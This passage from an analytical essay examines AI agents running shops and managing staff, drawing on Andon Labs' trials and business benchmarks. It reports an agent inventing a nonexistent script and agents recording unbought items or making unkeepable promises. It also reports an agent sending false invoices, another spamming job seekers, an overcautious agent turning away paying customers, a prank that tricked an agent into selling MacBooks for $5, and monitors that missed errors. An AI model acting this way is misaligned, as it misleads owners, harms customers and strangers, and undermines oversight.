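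METR's standard tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of by an automatic test. Staff managers normally work without clear feedback and have to seek out relevant information themselves. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks (2025)*, METR's original paper, notes that agents struggled under each of these conditions.

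The November update added tasks that call for judgement. Models had to design AI evaluations for METR's use, and METR's employees found none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models are improving at this too. Claude Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Success also depends heavily on the kind of work, ranging at OpenAI from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

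### From hours to weeks

According to METR, a time horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long an agent can work unattended, so an agent with a horizon of a working week can't necessarily manage people for a week. METR counts solving a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. A roster is closer to the maths problems, since most of its steps take a few minutes, but its steps depend on each other because they share one set of records and promises. An agent with a one-hour horizon might therefore run a simple roster for months, while one with a forty-hour horizon might fail in the first week.

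The owner needs to know how accurate the agent is on steps of a few minutes. If the half-life formula held for steps this short, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would succeed on 99.9% of tasks that take a person about three and a half minutes (40 hours divided by 693), which is roughly the length of a step in the roster. Then 95% of weeks would be free of errors.

The estimate is much worse with figures from real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times longer than those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times longer than those in Google's. Faisal puts the real-work horizons in this comparison at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. With an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, the same formula predicts 95% success on a three-and-a-half-minute step, and only 7% of weeks would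 be clean.

Neither result is a forecast for a shop, because the formula can't be trusted so far from the data. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because estimating one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that for tasks that take a person between about 2 and 30 minutes, the time needed barely predicts how hard the task is for an AI. Most of a shop manager's tasks fall in that range. A step may take a minute because it is trivial, like sending a reminder, or because an experienced manager already knows what Chloe means by "should be fine".

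The owner could instead count the agent's mistakes. To be 95% confident that the agent fails on fewer than one step in a thousand, the owner would need to see about 3,000 steps without a mistake, which would take a little over a year at 56 steps a week. By then the owner would probably have switched to a newer model, as Andon Labs did with both of its managers, and would have to start counting again. A developer could collect enough steps sooner by pooling records from many shops or by replaying past weeks.

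### Mistakes that are cheap to fix

Nobody expects a human manager to get through three months without a mistake either. The skilled people in METR's study failed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. Managers forget a holiday or double-book a Saturday, and the shop keeps running because someone notices. It therefore makes more sense to ask how much harm an agent's mistakes do than how many it makes.

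The cost of a mistake depends mainly on when someone notices it. Suppose correcting a mistake the day before a shift takes $5 of somebody's time, but a mistake nobody notices until the shop should have opened costs $300 in rent and lost sales. An agent with 99% accuracy makes 6.7 mistakes in twelve weeks. If a check catches nine in ten of them the day before, they cost about $230. An agent with 99.7% accuracy and no check makes two mistakes, which cost about $600. Without a check, an agent would need almost 99.9% accuracy to keep the cost to $230.

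Catching a mistake early doesn't always prevent harm. If the agent approves leave that it should have refused, the approval becomes harder to reverse once Ben buys a plane ticket, which he may do ten minutes later, a month before the shift. A day without a legally required rest period is a problem even if the shop opens on time. Someone also has to check for mistakes to catch them early, and evidently no one did before Luna's three-day closure.

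Mistakes are more likely to be caught when the roster goes out early. Suppose that on each day before a shift there is an even chance that a worker spots a mistake in the roster and reports it. A mistake in a roster sent out a week ahead then has less than a 1% chance of surviving until the shift, while one made the evening before has a 50% chance. The owner can therefore tolerate far more mistakes in next week's roster than in tonight's changes, and might reasonably let the agent draw up the roster alone but ask to approve last-minute changes.

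## Do the failures come from the model, the set-up or the experiment?

How to stop a shop from losing its roster depends on the cause. If the model was too weak, the owner can switch to a better one. If the tools, memory or instructions were poor, their designers can improve them without waiting for a new model. The trials may also not be representative, so agents in ordinary shops might fail more or less often than Luna and Mona did.

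### Newer models at a simulated vending machine

Luna probably opened Andon Market on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-priced model from early 2026, so some of its mistakes may already be out of date. Newer models do much better on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the successor to the simulation in which an agent reported a $2 fee to the FBI. An agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make money from a vending machine. Suppliers may try to cheat it, deliveries run late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. Andon Labs also added better tools for taking notes and setting reminders. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. These were some of the scores in September 2026:

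| Rank | Model | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |
| 9 | GPT-5.5 | $7,524 |
| 10 | GPT-5.6 Terra | $7,343 |

Sonnet 4.6 was not among the top ten of the 63 models. The record has risen by about $822 a month, and a straight line fits the successive records closely. The fit looks better than it is because records can only go up, but GPT-6 Astra still earned about twice as much as GPT-5.5.

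Andon Labs found that the best models kept using their tools at the same rate all year and bought stock at good prices. Steady tool use is relevant to rosters, because in the original simulation each model, on average, stopped selling before the end of a run. Haggling skill is much less relevant, and the simulated business has no employees.

A good score also doesn't guarantee good management of people or of a real business. GPT-5.6 Terra is in the top ten, but in Andon Labs' replays it never recommended dismissing the employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. GPT-5.6 Sol, in fourth place, had 24 hours to grow a real phone app in Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*. The app went from 61 users to 66, and the agent earned no money.

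Real vending machines became profitable as models improved. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese account of a post by Andon Labs, reports that the first agent to run a machine turned down good deals, but that by the end of 2025 the leading models could run one at a profit. The tools also improved over that period, at least in Project Vend, so better models can't fully explain the profits.

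### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

In December 2026 Andon Labs published *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), which ranks models by the profit they make from thinking up and running real businesses. Three of the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, ran five businesses each, and all 15 lost money.

In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business started with $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, a browser and email. Its agent could start other agents to help. The agents could not approach strangers to make a sale. They had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours and sell something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot. The businesses opened on 30 November and ran for 77 hours.

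| Model | Sales | Smallest loss | Largest loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $18 | $254 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $95 | $503 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $130 | $311 | $256 |

Astra came first because it risked the least. It spent $65 per business on advertising and sold nothing, so an agent that left all five accounts untouched would have beaten it. Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service for a business, and it took the delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers. It also filed 21 requests for human help. Faisal writes that the rules didn't allow this, but also that Neon completed tasks the other models sent to a human. A person therefore apparently did some of the work.

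Fable made most of the sales, including two orders of same-day funeral programmes for $338. That business still lost the most money of the 15, so it must have spent about $840.

MMM-Bench did not test staff management, so its results bear on Luna's roster only indirectly. The agents had no shifts to fill, and 77 hours was too short to show whether they would forget leave approved a month earlier. The most relevant detail is that Neon promised customers things it did not yet have, much as Luna offered a worker money from an account it did not have. Evidently, one of the strongest models of late 2026 can still make commitments without checking that it can keep them.

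The losses are weaker evidence than they look, because a person might have lost money too. All the sales came through Google ads, and Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, while businesses run by people typically manage about 4%. At 4%, with the same clicks, prices and costs, Fable's revenue would have been about $1,640 instead of $698. Its five businesses spent about $1,710, so they would still have made a small loss.

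### Faults in the tools

Some failures come from the set-up. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (August 2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI and technology companies. The software that connected the agents to Slack showed them only each sender's name. Pranksters created a profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. A better model might have questioned the price, but no model could have told the two people apart from the name alone. A staffing agent would have the same problem if it received the message "Ben here, I can't come tomorrow" without the sender's number.

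Luna told Sherwood News that it used Square for the shop's kiosk, Stripe for payments, Gusto for human resources and several of Andon Labs' own databases. But in a post for Andon Market's website, it wrote that some of its tools were buggy and others lacked features. The sources don't make clear whether any of these faults affected the roster. For instance, if the scheduling tool had failed to save a change, Luna could have drawn up a correct roster but been unable to find it the next morning.

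Waiting for people caused trouble too. At one of the vending machines, customers wanted refunds that only Andon Labs' staff could pay, and the staff didn't respond for a while. The agent acting as chief executive, running on Claude Sonnet 4, wrote increasingly frantic notes about a nuclear payment crisis and created many pointless tasks. It needed a way to record that the refunds were waiting for a person and to stop until that person answered. The model's tendency to escalate was also to blame, since most people can wait half an hour for a colleague without panicking.

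The August report also describes failures that better records would not have prevented. It attributes some false statements about orders to facts that had dropped out of the context window, or to agents that forgot to check. But when someone from Andon Labs asked a GPT-5 agent how it used Amazon, the agent described a nonexistent script for filling shopping carts. When questioned further, it gave the script's name and a list of its inputs.

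### Instructions and reminders

Andon Labs blames its agents' eagerness to please on training, saying the models were evidently "trained not for effectively running a business, but for being a helpful chatbot". An agent on Claude Sonnet 4 sold a customer $50,000 of credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit. During the same promotion, it agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1.

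Reminders helped, though. After someone questioned the promotion's finances, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders. Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal, and asking whether a plan was feasible, often corrected its behaviour without any change to the model. At Andon Market, Luna likewise found its handbook as soon as somebody told it to look.

The original instructions can also push an agent too far in one direction. Andon Labs told Mona to be friendly and easygoing, which may have encouraged it to approve every holiday. But Luna was just as lenient, and its known instruction was to make a profit, so Mona's instructions can't be the whole explanation.

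Telling agents to pursue profit without clear limits can be worse. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each received $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing. Qwen 3.8 had sent strangers more than $12,000 in invoices for work it hadn't done, and Grok 4.5 had collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and spammed them. In MMM-Bench, which banned unsolicited sales messages, Astra instead turned customers away. The two tests used different models, so the instructions may explain only part of the difference.

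### Too many requests at once

Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs says that agents do better the simpler the operation is, and considers the vending machine their best business so far. Lichtenberg reports that about 25 journalists at Fortune tested an agent called Vendo, which had to buy supplies for a conference. When it received dozens of requests at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded some items as bought when they weren't. It rushed to order everything the night before the conference, and the supplies arrived just in time. "When it has a singular task, it's really good," Petersson said.

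His remark is consistent with either a weak model or a poor set-up. A stronger model might keep track of dozens of orders in one context window. A better harness could instead give each order its own record and a separate run, so that the model never had to track them all at once. Managing a small staff creates the same problem on a smaller scale. The agent may learn of Ana's sick day, Ben's leave and Chloe's swap before it has settled any of them, and all three change the same roster.

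An agent that leaves three days without staff has failed at a simple task, so the difficulty of scheduling doesn't explain every failure. The agent's other duties may also contribute, because a shop manager has to deal with stock, suppliers, payments and repairs as well. Andon Labs could test how much these duties matter by giving the roster to an agent with no other work.

### The same model in different harnesses

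The best way to separate the model's effect from the set-up's would be to run one model in several harnesses on the same month of shop messages, then repeat with another model. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for staffing. Andon Labs replayed the dismissal with different models, which shows how much the choice of model matters but not how much the harness does.

Evidence from other kinds of work is mixed on how much the set-up matters. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's blog, reports that the same model's scores on a coding benchmark differed by 5.2 percentage points across three harnesses. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko likewise found that an agent's sense of time depended much less on the harness than on the model. In PM-Bench's simulated week, though, a structured list of commitments helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete far more of its due tasks.

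Those results are compatible. A coding agent can usually find what it needs by opening a file, whichever harness it runs in. An agent that must act on a promise three weeks later depends on the harness to store the promise and start the agent when the promise is due. A better set-up would therefore probably help a staffing agent much more than a coding agent.

MMM-Bench instead compared three models on the same platform, Pion, which Andon Labs built for its own shops. Fable made 11 sales and Astra made none, so the model affects how an agent runs a business even when the tools are the same. In Stockholm, replacing Gemini with GPT-5.5 changed how Mona treated the baristas but did not keep the café stocked.

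In September 2026 Andon Labs opened Pion to outsiders as a research preview with a waiting list. The company, quoted on Slashdot, describes persistent agents with access to email, phone, banking, a browser and secure computing environments. It wants many more businesses on the platform than it could run itself. If some of them employ people and publish their records, researchers will be able to see whether owners who give different instructions run into the same scheduling failures. But these businesses would all share Pion's faults, so researchers would still need to test other harnesses.

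### Two shops and nothing to compare them with

Andon Labs runs the only two well-documented businesses that have put an agent in charge of employees for months. The company supplied most of the evidence, chose the tools and decided when to intervene. It also benefits from the attention, as Barmann pointed out, and since September it has had a platform to promote.

The publicity could bias the record in either direction. A company that wants customers for Pion has a reason to present its agents as capable. But a funny mistake, like the 1,000 toilet seat covers, is more likely to reach the public than a fortnight of correct rosters. Nobody has published how many shifts Luna filled correctly, so there is no way to calculate how often it fails.

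On 25 April, 15 days after the opening, The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reported that scheduling errors had closed the shop for the past three days. If the shop was meant to open daily, it had lost roughly a fifth of its opening days to these errors. That is a very poor rate for a manager, but it comes from the first two weeks of one shop, when a human manager would also have been learning the job. There is no comparable count for the months that followed.

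In passages that Slashdot quotes, a reporter from the local news site SFGate who visited the shop in September makes a broader criticism, that the experiment "hasn't been set up to yield proper results". He finds the shop empty on a sunny weekday afternoon and stocked with things that resemble joke Christmas presents. To buy an Olipop soda he has to telephone Luna, although a clerk is standing in front of him, and Luna tells him that the shop doesn't sell lollipops. He concludes that Luna can't make a profit, sells nothing people want and needs humans to approve its decisions.

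We can't tell from Luna's shop whether an AI makes a worse manager than a person, because no human has run a similar shop with the same budget, stock and rent. A person with an expensive lease and no retail experience might have lost as much as Luna did. Petersson doubts that people can do much better than an agent at running a vending machine. Testing that claim would also require a matched comparison, and the original Vending-Bench had only one human player.

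The lack of a comparison matters less for identifying the kinds of mistake agents make. Luna approved a month of work without a day off, which would need fixing even if human managers made the same mistake just as often. To compare the rates, Andon Labs could have Luna and a human manager alternate months running the shop with the same staff, then count the hours without cover and the changes workers received at short notice.

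### Visitors who come for the AI

Novelty makes sales a poor measure of how well an agent runs a shop. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) argued soon after the opening that most of Andon Market's income would come from tourists who wanted to film the shop and perhaps buy a mug. In Stockholm, journalists drew opposite conclusions from the same early weeks. Landymore reported on 12 May that the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its budget, and claimed in his headline that the agent was driving it out of business. Three days later, a PYMNTS headline claimed that business had boomed. The sales may have reflected curiosity, and most of the early trade had gone by November. The spending may have reflected the cost of setting up, so neither headline is good evidence of how well Mona managed the café.

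Curious visitors can also make an agent look worse. According to the August 2025 report, people tried to trick the vending machine agents several times a day at every site. Andon Labs welcomed this as free safety testing but acknowledged that it made the trials less realistic. Few customers at an ordinary café try tricks such as buying a laptop for $5. Pranks can't explain the roster failures, though, because those involved a handful of employees who wanted the shop to open.

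### Andon Labs' reasons for the trials

The founders deny that they want to build a chain of AI-run shops. In Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), they say they are doing this because "we believe this future is coming regardless". Hanna Petersson told the Associated Press that the café would show what ethical questions arise when an AI employs people. More broadly, the company wants to know when AI systems will be able to acquire money and other resources by themselves. An AI with harmful aims could use its earnings to pursue them, so the company wants to study this ability before it becomes dangerous.

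These reasons answer part of SFGate's criticism. A trial meant to expose problems can succeed even if the shop loses money. Two weeks after the opening, Luna predicted a profit within three months. In KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the founders called that unlikely but expected models to improve. They have since said that each new model runs the shops noticeably better. That is the company's own impression, and monthly counts of missed shifts and forgotten requests would be much more convincing.

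Andon Labs also concedes that large numbers of unattended businesses would cause more accidents, and says strong automatic monitoring has to come first. Its experience in 2025 supports this. It used other models to monitor the vending machine agents, but they were given only short stretches of messages and often couldn't tell whether a statement was true. Such a monitor would not notice if an agent approved leave in May and forgot it in June.

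### Repairs that hide mistakes

Human review makes an agent's record look better than its work. Reviewers at Andon Labs stopped an agent from emailing the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to license algorithms for a vending machine business. A person also had to approve every purchase, which prevented anyone from receiving a MacBook for $5. A count of only sent emails and placed orders would have missed both mistakes. Even with this regular help, none of the seven machines had made a meaningful profit by August 2025.

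When shop staff fix an AI's mistakes, the fixes are harder to count because they seldom leave a record. A report of the day's sales, for example, wouldn't show which instructions a clerk was right to ignore. One of Luna's clerks told IEEE Spectrum, as quoted by Slashdot, that it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's instructions to check something in the back, because going would leave the sales floor unattended. Luna also keeps mistaking an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster, and asks him to pick it up. He still calls Luna a decent manager.

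The number of visible failures depends on the staff as well as the agent. Suppose two shops each use an agent that makes 20 mistakes a month. Experienced workers in the first shop quietly fix 15 of them, while new workers in the second fix 5. The owners see 5 failures in the first shop and 15 in the second, and might conclude that the first shop's agent is three times as reliable.

Researchers could estimate how many mistakes go unnoticed by comparing two lists. Suppose the staff write down 12 mistakes in a month, a reviewer finds ten in the agent's logs, and six are on both lists. The staff noticed six of the reviewer's ten, or 60%. If they noticed the same share of all mistakes, the total is 12 / 0.6 = 20, including four that neither the staff nor the reviewer noticed. The method assumes that the staff and the reviewer notice mistakes independently. But both will tend to catch the most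 obvious ones, so the true total is probably higher.

### Help that leaves the agent nothing to do

The backstop can also make an agent look more passive than it would be alone. If Chloe sees that nobody is due on Saturday and opens the shop herself, the agent gets no message about the gap to react to and has no record of a mistake to learn from. An agent may also leave work to people because it knows they are there. Luna wrote that it asks the staff or "the Board" when it needs something physical done. Andon Labs guarantees the staff's wages, so they get paid even if Luna neglects the shop.

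The trials without much human help suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Agents in Vending-Bench 2 are told that they will get no support, and the best models stay active all year. But Bottleneck Labs found that almost all of its agents chose to sleep for most of the 72 hours, even though nobody was standing by to run their businesses for them. One agent, running on Muse, slept for more than 40 hours without a break.

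Luna's staff could test whether their quiet repairs keep Luna from acting. On randomly chosen days, they would report any gap in next week's roster to Luna as soon as they noticed it. On the other days, they would say nothing and wait until the day before the shift to fix the gap themselves. If Luna fills gaps only when somebody reports them, the quiet repairs are not what keeps it from acting.
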